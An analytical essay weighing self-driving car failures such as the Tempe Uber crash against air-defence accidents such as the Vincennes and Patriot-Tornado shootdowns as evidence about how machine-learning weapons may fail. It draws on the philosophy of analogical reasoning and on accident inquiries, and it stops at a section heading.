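# Self-driving car failures and air-defence accidents as evidence about machine-learning weapons

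## The dispute and the systems it compares

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have used a few kinds for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft. People who want to know how future autonomous weapons will fail usually start with accidents involving these air-defence systems, and they often cite two. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for an attacking fighter. In 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile, and its operators fired, killing the two airmen aboard.

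Engineers wrote by hand the criteria that both systems used to recognise aircraft and missiles. Designers of newer weapons want software that learns from examples, and the best-documented failures of such software have happened on roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the street, after its software had failed to settle on a classification for her. Two years earlier Joshua Brown had died in a Tesla while Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, was steering. The question is whether the Tempe accident is better evidence about machine-learning weapons than the accident in which a battery mistook a Tornado for a missile.

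### From sensor to action

Self-driving cars and machine-learning weapons run the same loop. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, describes it in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) as sense, think, act. The machine takes in data through sensors, processes the data with control software, and acts on the result without further human intervention. Most failures occur in the "think" step, so it helps to split that step into smaller ones.

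| Step | What happens | Car with learned perception | Patriot-type battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Instruments collect raw signals | Cameras, radar, lidar (a laser range-finder) | Radar |
| Detect | Software reports that something is there | Learned | Hand-written |
| Classify | Software gives the object a label | Learned: pedestrian, bicycle, vehicle | Hand-written: aircraft, ballistic missile, anti-radiation missile |
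| Track | Software joins successive positions into one record, the object's track | Usually hand-written | Hand-written |
| Predict | Software estimates where the object will go | Learned or hand-written | Hand-written, from the physics of flight |
| Decide | Software or a person chooses a response | Usually hand-written rules and thresholds | Hand-written rules, with an operator who approves or can stop the shot |
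| Act | Machinery carries out the response | Brakes and steering | Launcher and interceptor |

Some designers depart from this usual arrangement. More importantly, an error at one step carries over to later steps. Prediction depends on the label, since a pedestrian and a lorry move differently. In a weapon, the label also determines which rules of engagement apply. Once the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, its crew had permission to fire in self-defence.

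Good sensors do not make up for a bad model that processes their data. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former US Navy fighter pilot, describes how a Cruise robotaxi hit the back of an articulated bus in 2023. She attributes the crash to a model that estimated the bus's length from that of an ordinary bus and rejected the lidar data that showed it correctly.

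Some newer cars don't fit clearly into the table. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS conference on machine learning, Cummings describes "end-to-end" systems that map raw sensor data directly to steering and braking. Investigators have a harder time finding the step at which an error began in such a system, because there may be no separate label to look up.

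### Written or learned, supervised or not

Arguments about these machines tend to confuse where the software got its criteria with how much a person still does.

Rule-based automation classifies or acts on criteria that engineers wrote, such as a speed or an altitude limit. An engineer can look up the rule and see why an object met it. With learned perception, nobody writes the criteria. Developers show the software many labelled examples, and training adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs match the labels. The software then classifies by whatever regularities in the examples helped it match the labels, including accidental ones. The ICRC gives the case of a program trained on pictures of cats on chairs, which might afterwards recognise cats only when they are on chairs, or report a cat wherever there is a chair. A hand-written rule can also be wrong or fail in a situation its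 author never imagined, but it does not pick up accidental patterns from training examples.

Cummings instead draws the line at determinism, saying that a neural network's output will differ every time it runs, even on the same input. That claim is too strong, because a trained network whose parameters stay fixed will ordinarily give the same answer to exactly the same image, and text generators vary largely because developers add randomness to the choice of words. In practice, though, a car on the street never gets exactly the same image twice, and a small change of light or angle can change the label the network assigns. In later sections, "classification instability" means repeated label changes of this kind.

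Driving automation can be divided by what people still do. An automated driving system is meant to do the whole driving task within set conditions, while driver assistance steers and brakes but needs a human driver to keep watching. *The Problem of Autonomy* (2020) similarly distinguishes autonomous vehicles from functions such as cruise control, which a driver supervises while staying in active control. Uber was testing an automated driving system in Tempe; Tesla's Autopilot is driver assistance. The distinction is less clear in practice, since the Uber car carried a person whose job was to take over, and robotaxi companies, as Cummings points out, still rely on remote operators.

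The matching distinction among weapons is between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for a person to approve. The ICRC cites a non-exhaustive count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute of 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 could select and attack targets by themselves, and 50 used automatic target recognition only to advise an operator. Most of the autonomous weapons ran on simple hand-written rules. The ICRC also notes that a software upgrade alone might turn a remote-controlled weapon into an autonomous one.

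The Patriot air-defence system can be switched between semi-automatic and automatic modes. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that in semi-automatic mode the system will not fire until an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it will fire unless an operator stops it. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, uses the standard terms, in which a human is "in the loop" when the machine waits for approval, "on the loop" when it proceeds under supervision, and "out of the loop" when nobody can intervene in time. Hawley, who has 35 years of experience with the Patriot, is less confident in such labels because an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

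How a system's perception is built and who makes the final decision vary independently. A Patriot in automatic mode has hand-written perception software and a person who is supposed to intervene. A Tesla on Autopilot also has a person who is supposed to intervene, but its perception is learned. A program that picks out vehicles in drone video uses learned perception too, but an analyst must approve its results. The system in an old air-defence accident can therefore closely resemble a future weapon in one of these respects and hardly at all in the other. Much of the disagreement over analogies arises because writers have different respects in mind.

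### Who argues from which accidents

Bode and Watts (2021) make the fullest case from air defence in *Meaning-less Human Control*. They catalogued automated and autonomous features in 28 air-defence systems and examined four sets of failures: the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in 2014, and a Ukrainian airliner over Iran in 2020, and the Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft. They concluded that as machines took over more tasks, operators went from active control to passive supervision, and ended up with a role that was both small and impossibly complex. The systems contained no learned perception, but that hardly matters for this conclusion.

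Much the same is true of Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who led the Army's efforts to improve the vigilance of Patriot crews after 2003. Hawley mentions self-driving cars, but he reasons from the weapon to the car, arguing that if trained crews could not stay alert and step in at the right moment, drivers will not either. He also anticipates the reply that newer technology has made the Patriot's lessons obsolete, and parodies it as "We're better now, and that old stuff doesn't apply." His warning holds for the role left to the human, which is his main concern, but it offers little evidence about how a learned classifier will mistake one object for another.

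Other writers draw broader lessons from the Patriot. Kelsey Atherton, a journalist who covers military technology, opens Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* with the Tornado and treats it as a guide to the errors that AI will bring to war. The article says the battery's trouble in identifying targets illustrates how hard it is to get accurate training data. But the Patriot had no training data in this sense. The causes the article lists include the way the system classified targets, a failure of the electronic signal that marks friendly aircraft, and communications equipment that was still in transit from the United States. These causes offer real lessons, but not about what a network learns from its examples.

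The point about data comes from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), where Holland Michel (2021) argued in *Known Unknowns* that autonomous systems will meet conditions in war that their data did not prepare them for, and that they are certain to fail in ways that cannot be foreseen in detail. The argument is based on how such systems are built and does not depend on evidence from accidents. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* raised similar worries and quoted Holland Michel. One of its examples was a Tesla that misread a speed-limit sign because researchers had stuck tape on it.

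Scharre, a former director at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote the preface to *Patriot Wars* and calls its lessons vital for lethal systems. In his 2016 paper, he uses cars as everyday illustrations, noting for example that the same vehicle is more hazardous on a crowded street than on a closed track.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has come to draw on self-driving cars as well as weapons. ICRC (2016) proposed learning about emerging technology from weapons already in service. Two years later the ICRC convened experts to draw on experience with civilian autonomous systems, and the paper that followed uses driving cases in two ways. It lists the fatal crash of 2018 as a missed detection, meaning that the system failed to report something that was there, although the car's sensors had registered the woman. It also compares a driver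 who has no time to take back control and brake with an air-defence operator who has no time to stop a shot at a friendly aircraft. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* suggests that civilian discussions about the safety of self-driving cars may hold lessons for war, a more cautious claim than that the crashes themselves do.

Lawyers have considered the two technologies together for another purpose. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024) is about when the programmers of autonomous weapons and of self-driving cars are criminally responsible. That question does not depend on the two technologies failing in the same way.

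Cummings has argued most persistently that the failures of self-driving cars are evidence about weapons. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she called machine learning and computer vision the Achilles' heel of all autonomous systems, military and civilian, and classed the Patriot as mainly automated, not autonomous. She showed a network mislabelling a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in odd positions, and noted that a bus on its side is rare in traffic but that unusual poses are typical of a battlefield. Yet the two military accidents she discussed at length, the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the downing of two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994, were human mistakes. In a Carnegie Council interview (2021), she compared a fighter jet that guesses wrongly about its target to a car that guesses wrongly about a pedestrian.

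The later papers rely on crash records. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, says this is because armed forces do not share data on how their AI performs, while American regulators require companies to report crashes. The paper sorts self-driving crashes in California in 2023 into four groups.

- Possible false alarms, in which a car brakes for something that is not there and the driver behind runs into it, account for 50 per cent.
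- Poor handling of unexpected actions by others accounts for 33 per cent.
- Missed detections account for 10 per cent.
- Bad plans made from correct perception account for the remaining 7 per cent.

The largest of these figures is also the least certain, because a rear-end collision alone doesn't show that the car in front braked for an obstacle that wasn't there. Cummings notes that about 30 per cent of crashes with human drivers are also rear-end collisions. Her 2025 paper reports only about twice as many false alarms as missed detections, while the 2026 breakdown reports five times as many. It seems safe to conclude that false alarms happen and that developers did not expect so many, but their share of all crashes remains uncertain. The 2025 paper's case against generative AI relies heavily on tests of GPT-4, now an old model, but the crash evidence does not depend on that case.

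The proposed remedies vary with the analogy, from a focus on crews among those who start from air-defence accidents to a focus on software among those who start from self-driving cars. Bode and Watts want international law to secure conditions under which an operator can understand and question the machine's targeting. Hawley asks for longer training, earned trust and a better way of developing systems. Cummings thinks that weapons move too fast for useful oversight in the moment, and so asks for certification beforehand and testing on physical ranges, since simulation did not reveal how often cars brake for nothing.

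Nobody appears to have published the full argument that road accidents are the closer analogue. Cummings comes nearest, but she never compares the cars with the Patriot or the Vincennes, and she justifies using road data mainly by the lack of military data. She also says that the great majority of AI in weapons is still rule-based, which makes road accidents a better guide to weapons in development than to those in service.

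The argument depends on four claims. The first is that the weapons in question will recognise targets by learned perception. The second is that cars already recognise objects this way, while the Patriot of 2003 and the Vincennes did not. The third is that recognition failures come mostly from how the software learned, and much less from where it operates. The fourth is that the differences between a battlefield and a street, such as an enemy who tries to deceive the sensors, do not change those failures too much for the comparison to hold. It is fairly easy to check how the machines recognise objects, but much harder to establish whether their failures depend on the software or the setting. Hawley would add that the worst accidents may not begin with recognition.

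## When an accident in one system is evidence about another

To draw a lesson for future weapons from the Tornado shootdown or the Tempe crash is to reason by analogy. One machine failed in a certain way, another resembles it, and so the other may fail in that way too. Philosophers have identified conditions under which such reasoning succeeds, mostly using examples from science. These conditions help in choosing between road crashes and air-defence accidents as evidence.

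### How an argument by analogy works

*Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives the general form of an argument from analogy. If a source case resembles a target case in some known respects and has a further feature, the target plausibly has that feature too. In this dispute, the source is an accident that investigators have studied, the target is a weapon whose failures few people have had a chance to study, and the further feature is a way of failing.

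Counting similarities is not a reliable way to judge such an argument. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher, thought that if two things agreed in nine out of ten known properties, the probability that they would agree in the next was 0.9, but nobody knows how to count properties, and whoever makes the argument chooses the list. A Patriot battery and a future autonomous launcher both belong to an army, fire missiles and have a crew under orders, so on that list the Patriot is far more similar to the launcher than any car is. Someone who lists cameras, training images and neural networks will find the car more similar.

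Extra similarities can even mislead. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to think that Mars could support simple life. They are a better reason to expect life on Mars 3.5 billion years ago than today, even though Mars resembles Antarctica more closely now, because the planet was probably warmer then and cold hinders life.

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, argued in 1966 that the important relations in an analogy are the causal ones within each case, rather than the resemblances between cases. She accepted an analogy only if the shared features were causally connected to the predicted feature in the source case, and if there was no strong reason to deny the same kind of connection in the target case. She also rejected an analogy once an essential property of the source turned out to be missing from the target. For instance, physicists had modelled heat on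 the flow of a fluid, but by her standard that analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

Hesse never defined "essential", and a property can be essential to one conclusion and irrelevant to another. Paul Bartha addressed this in 2010 by first stating exactly how the known features led to the result in the source, which he calls the prior association. Only the features that this association relies on are critical, and the argument fails if the target is known to lack any of them. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so one might guess by analogy that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. A critic who objects that boxes have three dimensions has to find a step in the proof about rectangles that cannot work in three dimensions.

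Similarly, the fact that a car is not a weapon weakens the evidence from self-driving car failures only if those failures depended on something that a weapon lacks.

### Comparing mechanisms without going in a circle

Bartha's procedure is difficult to apply in practice. Checking that the cause of a crash will also operate in a weapon seems to require knowing how the weapon fails, and anyone who already knew that would not need the crash as evidence. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about how biologists and social scientists apply findings from one population to another.

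Steel's solution, which he calls comparative process tracing, is to compare the two mechanisms at only a few stages. Researchers first work out, stage by stage, how the cause produces its effect in the source. They then compare the target with the source only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ in a way that would change the result. Late stages are especially useful because a difference earlier in the chain will often show up there.

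In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott discusses Steel's main example, aflatoxins, which are poisons produced by mould. They cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and feeding them to people to find out which animal is the better guide would be unethical. Researchers instead compared how the three species break the poison down. The first phase was similar in all of them, but in the second, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in the laboratory also showed the same kind of mutation as the cells of living rats. The rat was therefore the better model for humans, even though rats are much more like mice than like humans. Defenders of the road cases likewise have to show that a car, despite its outward differences, matches the new weapon at the stage where the failure arises, and that the Patriot does not.

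Engineers could test for such a match without waiting for a weapon to kill the wrong person. They could show overturned or half-hidden vehicles to a target-recognition program and see whether its labels change from one frame to the next the way a self-driving car's labels do.

Khosrowi (2019) argues in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that Steel's method is much less help in predicting an effect in the target than in explaining one already observed there. This applies at least to researchers who rely on statistical data from the target, and Khosrowi suggests that they may need qualitative evidence too. The aflatoxin research was explanatory, since researchers already knew that people exposed to the poison had more liver cancer. Most claims about future weapons are predictions, so even thin reports of how learned target recognition has performed in war provide evidence that no number of road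 crashes can replace.

### The argument for road cases

These conditions allow a stricter version of the argument for road cases. Each premise below is in italics, followed by the strongest objection to it.

1. *An accident in one system is evidence about another to the extent that the two share the cause of the failure.* In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted, correctly, that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, and he based this on twelve resemblances between lightning and laboratory electricity without knowing of any causal link.
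2. *The new risk in autonomous weapons lies in learned perception.* A weapon could label every object correctly and still attack one that it should not, with nobody in a position to stop it.
3. *The road cases are failures of learned perception, and the air-defence cases are not.* The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents, included the inattention of the person at the wheel in the probable cause of both the Tempe crash and the one that killed Joshua Brown.
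4. *The road record is good enough to show the cause.* An NTSB staff member said of Brown's crash that the data were enough to establish that the car had not detected the truck but not enough to establish why, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*.
5. *Therefore road cases are the better evidence about how autonomous weapons will fail.*

Franklin's example is a weaker objection than it seems. He had a strong correlation across many properties, and he still asked for an experiment. A single accident shows no correlation, so unless we know its cause, it is little evidence about another machine. Large collections of crashes might show correlations that support predictions, as Franklin's did.

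The claim about where the new risk lies applies mainly to weapons in development, since most of those in service still follow hand-written rules.

The objection about inattentive people is harder to answer. It shows that "road case" is too coarse a category, though it does not show that perception worked in these crashes, because an accident can have several causes and the NTSB singles out the ones it considers decisive. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on moral responsibility in military teams that include AI, finds several failures in the Tempe crash alone. It describes how the car's software changed its label for the victim, but it also questions whether the operator deserved all the blame, and points out that Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one the year before. Even a perception failure may not come from the learned software. Modern perception systems combine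 learned software with older methods, as *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) notes, so a wrong output can come from hand-written code.

The quality of the record varies with the kind of failure. Cummings says the cause of false alarms, her largest category of crashes, is unknown, though there is some evidence that shadows contribute and a suspicion that low sun does too. For these crashes, the record supports a claim about what cars do but provides very little evidence about why they do it.

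The conclusion would not follow even if every premise were true. The premises don't rule out a critical difference between a street and a battlefield, so the cause of a road failure might also be present in a weapon but have quite different effects there. The word "better" also has to be tied to a specific question, because an accident can be good evidence on one point and poor evidence on another.

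### Four tests for an accident

Philosophers have no formula for deciding when an accident in one system is evidence about another. John Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that they never will, because only particular facts about the things compared can justify an analogy. He is probably right, but there are still four facts to look for whenever someone offers an accident as evidence about a weapon.

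- Shared cause: the thing that produced the failure must also be present in the weapon. A badly drawn classification rule in a Patriot tells against other hand-written rules, but a learned classifier has no such rule to get wrong.
- Comparable task: whatever failed, whether software or a person, must have been doing much the same job. A car mostly needs to know what is in its way and where it is going, while a weapon may have to distinguish an enemy's lorry from a farmer's.
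- Comparable setting: the conditions that brought about the failure, or would have prevented it, must hold in both places. Drivers rarely try to fool one another's cameras, and soldiers often have good reason to.
- Adequate record: investigators must have been able to establish what happened inside the system. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the cause is shared.

These tests assess whether an accident supports a particular conclusion, and some matter more than others. If the accident is poorly documented, its cause remains uncertain however similar the two systems are. A difference in setting may only weaken the inference, or may even strengthen it if the battlefield is harsher than the setting where the accident happened.

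### Possible, how, and how often

People use accidents to support three kinds of claim, and they need different amounts of evidence for each.

The easiest claim to support is that a certain failure is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes arguments that make a hypothesis worth investigating from arguments that give it a degree of probability, and a claim of possibility needs only the first kind. If one car has braked hard for an obstacle that was not there, that is enough reason to test a weapon for false alarms.

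An accident in another system can explain how a weapon might fail only if investigators can trace the chain of events from the sensor to the action, and if the weapon shares the relevant links in that chain. A single accident can be enough if the record is detailed, just as one careful dissection can show how a joint works.

A single accident cannot establish how often a failure will happen. That rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail, but investigators examine an accident because it happened, so they do not see the many similar occasions on which nothing went wrong. Cummings's percentages have the same gap because they are shares of crashes, not crashes per mile or per object detected.

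A reliable rate from the roads would still not carry over to a battlefield. Khosrowi explains that two populations can differ in the structure of a mechanism, in the strength of its effects, or simply in how common the relevant conditions are. The last of these is enough to ruin an estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier mislabels 0.1 per cent of vehicles in ordinary positions and 10 per cent of those in odd positions, such as on their sides. If one vehicle in a thousand on the road is in an odd position, the overall error rate is

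0.999 × 0.1% + 0.001 × 10% ≈ 0.11%.

If one in five is in an odd position on a battlefield, it is

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.08%.

The software is identical and fails for the same reason in both places, yet it fails about nineteen times as often in the second. Steel's theory has the same limit. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo 2009), a review of Steel's book, sets out the central theorem, which lets us infer that a cause makes a difference in the target if the mechanism is intact in at least some cases and does not also produce the opposite effect. The theorem does not establish how large the difference is.

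Sometimes a comparison can at least show whether a risk is likely to be higher or lower in the second system. Trott notes that aflatoxin left less of one kind of DNA damage in rats than in human cells, so the effect in rats may be a lower bound for the effect in people. Similarly, the error rate of self-driving cars might be a minimum for a weapon if everything that makes errors more likely is more common in war. That condition is doubtful, because armies can restrict a weapon to places much emptier than a city street.

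### One crash, two conclusions

The crash that killed Joshua Brown near Williston, Florida, is strong evidence about inattentive supervisors and weak evidence about classifiers.

The summary of the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* attributes the driver's inattention to overreliance on the automation, which a weapon that usually works could also encourage. The driver had to watch a machine and step in within seconds, much like the operator of a Patriot in automatic mode. Soldiers are trained and on duty, but Hawley's experience with Patriot crews suggests that this helps less than one would hope. The crash is also well documented. The NTSB reported that in 37 minutes on Autopilot, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The agency considers hands on the wheel a poor measure of attention, but the driver also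 neither braked nor steered away from a truck crossing ahead in clear daylight. The crash therefore shows that a supervisor can fail in this way and helps explain how, but it does not show how many drivers do the same.

The evidence about the classifier is much poorer. Investigators recovered no camera images of the crash and had to rely on Tesla's own software to read the car's data. The NTSB also concluded that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path. The record therefore doesn't show whether the learned software missed something it should have recognised or the car did only what its engineers intended. A weapons designer would respond to a recognition failure by looking at the training data, and to a design limit by restricting where the system may operate.

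## What failed in the air-defence accidents

The error began with the crew in the Vincennes accident and with the computer in the Tornado accident, although the two are usually cited together in arguments about autonomous weapons. The Vincennes's computer correctly recorded that an airliner was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending. In the other accident, a Patriot battery's computer misidentified the Tornado, a friendly aircraft, and the crew believed it.

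### The airliner that kept climbing

On 3 July 1988, Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late on a short flight to Dubai. Civilian and military aircraft shared the airport. Near the airliner's route, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system that combines a powerful radar with computers that track aircraft and help the crew engage them. Seven minutes after take-off, two of the ship's missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

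Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, and his report, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1988), relies heavily on the ship's data tapes. They show the airliner climbing steadily inside its assigned corridor until the first missile hit it at 13,500 feet. Its transponder, which answers radio queries with a code, sent only a civilian one. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain, Will Rogers, might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

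The crew's first mistake involved the transponder. Military aircraft can also reply in Mode II, which airliners do not use. The operator responsible for identification had selected the airliner on the screen, but the equipment was still set to pick up replies from around Bandar Abbas, because its reception zone did not move with the selected target. It picked up a Mode II reply with a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground, since the atmosphere was carrying radio signals unusually far that day. The operator announced an F-14. Another officer jumped up and said that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement, but the crew kept the F-14 label.

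When the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, a petty officer began calling out that it was losing height, although the display at that console would have shown it climbing. Medical officers whom Fogarty consulted suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts information that does not fit. Fogarty also allowed that the petty officer might simply have confused range with altitude on the display, or might have called out only the range, which really was falling, and been misunderstood. Later recollections were unreliable too. One supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the airliner did not pass that height until 33 seconds after the missile had hit it.

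A different explanation is that a reused track number misled Rogers. Aegis gives every track a number, and the Vincennes first reported the airliner as 4474. The system then adopted 4131, the number that a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had given the same aircraft. According to Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, the computer reassigned 4474 to an American jet descending towards its carrier, so when Rogers asked about 4474, he received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, treats this account as possible but unproven.

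Fogarty did not offer this explanation. He ruled out a mix-up over the data link between the ships because he found that no second aircraft carried the number 4131 at the time. But his timeline shows that, shortly before the launch, an operator briefly selected track 4474, which was by then 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Some of the crew remembered the airliner's speed as about 450 knots, when it was actually about 380. The match with track 4474 suggests the crew may have confused the two tracks, but the entry shows no descent and does not establish that anyone passed those figures to Rogers.

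The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. Rogers already faced an unidentified aircraft from a partly military airfield, heading straight for his ship and not responding to warnings, and he had less than five minutes to decide. If Crowe was right, a clearer altitude display might not have saved the airliner.

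Crowe also pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and people had to make that judgement. In a weapon with learned perception, software would make it. The Vincennes accident is therefore evidence about what people do with accurate data under stress, not about how machines misclassify targets. David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, judged the contact to be an airliner, but Cox relates that he kept this to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its better radar, had better information.

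### The Tornado and the missile criteria

In the Tornado accident, the Patriot system did misclassify the target. The aircraft was the second of a pair returning to a base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. It had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when the Patriot's missile hit it. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

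The Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to a friend-or-foe query. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many different anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Cove, an Australian Army website, concludes that an automatic system will work within whatever parameters people give it.

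A friend-or-foe reply from the Tornado could have prevented the mistake, but two separate failures left the battery without one. The battery's encrypted query was working, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery had no direct link to its headquarters because its communications equipment was still in transit, and the board suspected that this had made the codes harder to get.

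The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew had practised against generic threats but had not practised recognising false alarms. According to a US Central Command report quoted by FlightGlobal, the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The board concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

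The board that investigated the Tornado accident listed eight contributory factors, and only one, the classification criteria, concerns the step that machine learning would take over. Replacing the criteria with a trained network would not fix a transponder that fails without warning, a battery cut off from the wider air picture, or a crew that has learned to trust its display. The network would also have to work from the same incomplete information, because software cannot recover a transponder reply that the aircraft never sent. The accident is therefore useful evidence about ambiguous tracks.

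### Brittle logic and human supervisors

The Tornado accident did not surprise Hawley. He had long considered the Patriot's engagement logic "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. An engineer at the main contractor once told him that the algorithms for automatic mode had come from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s.

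Once a person had authorised Safeguard to begin, its computer controlled most of the engagement. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a system built to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where the tolerance for risk was very high. The Patriot operates in lower, more crowded and confusing airspace, where misidentification is much more likely. Yet its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told operators not to use automatic mode at all.

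Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception, and in the 1991 Gulf War the Patriot's automatic mode seemed to work against Iraq's Scuds. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Patriots hit none of them, and the Army came to trust the automation more than it should have. It also reduced training and put less experienced people on the crews. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the human side of such automation, and one of the specialists who investigated the 2003 accidents later told him he had predicted everything that happened.

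Hawley counts two fratricides among 11 engagements of supposed ballistic missiles in 2003. The second was the shooting of an American F/A-18 in April. Two is a high share of the engagements, but not of the friendly aircraft the batteries tracked.

After the war, Major General Michael Vane asked Army researchers how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when their job was 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley answers that watching for something that almost never happens is hard mental work, and that a long run of correct results makes checking seem unnecessary. Someone who has only been monitoring must rebuild an understanding of the situation before stepping in, and operators lose skills they seldom use. Simulators are of limited help because the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene are the hardest to train for. Hawley still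 accepts highly automated defence against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm people who tried to approve every shot.

This account applies to any machine that is usually right but occasionally needs correcting within a minute. Hawley adds that specialists can predict the kinds of error such an arrangement will produce, but not when the errors will occur or how many there will be.

Decades of automation have left the operators of air-defence systems with control that Bode and Watts call "meaningless", because the systems are too fast and complex for operators to deliberate. Armed forces have come to regard this small role as appropriate, and Bode and Watts fear that this acceptance will undermine attempts to write a stronger standard into international law.

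The Tornado case fits this account well, since the Patriot crew followed the rules and had almost no basis for questioning the label. The Vincennes case fits less well, because the ship's crew still had to identify aircraft and believed one another over an accurate display. Both cases show that a person can be formally in charge of a decision but contribute very little to it.

Bode and Watts call for operators to understand the systems they use, and learned perception could make it harder to give them that understanding. Instructors could have warned the Patriot's crew that a descending aircraft with a transponder that isn't working might look like an anti-radiation missile. The developers of a trained network may not know its weaknesses well enough to give such a warning.

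### Decisions made years before

Ding also traces both accidents to a cause that predates the crews, the "waterfall" method of buying software. Officials fix the requirements at the start, and contractors then design, build and test in sequence, so users see the product late. By then, a confusing display or a newly discovered hazard is expensive to correct, and some hazards go unnoticed because no user was there to point them out.

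Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the main contractor for Aegis, wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He had used earlier systems of this type in the Vietnam War, but he lost the argument. Operators therefore had to subtract one altitude reading from another themselves, in the middle of a battle. Jaffe remembers the Navy's review of the software requirements as a single meeting of a few hours. An audit by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found many limitations in the Navy's testing of Aegis. The auditors had finished their interviews before the Vincennes fired, so hindsight did not shape what people told them.

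The Patriot's problems were also already known. Its trouble with friend-or-foe signals had appeared in exercises, and pilots disliked flying near the batteries because the radars so often locked on to them. Operational tests had shown that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in the operators' training.

Ding makes a strong case that the hazards were known or discoverable. It is less clear that the waterfall method kept them from being fixed, since complacency or a tight budget could have had the same effect. His contrasting example is the flight-planning software for the 2021 Kabul airlift, whose developers consulted users throughout and repaired faults within hours. But that software did not have to identify anything as hostile. Consulting users early works best when they can see what is wrong. An operator can complain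 about a missing altitude indicator, but is unlikely to complain about an object that a network will mislabel the first time it appears. The procurement lesson therefore applies more easily to a learned system's displays and controls than to its rare recognition errors.

Ding also gives a reason to be wary of evidence from roads. He studied military accidents partly because lessons from civilian fields such as air travel may not transfer. He argues that safety comes first in those fields, while armed forces have to balance it against effectiveness. A Patriot crew that holds its fire may die if the missile is real. This difference affects when a system or crew should act on a detection much more than it affects whether software can recognise a lorry.

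### Can a written rule fail like a trained one?

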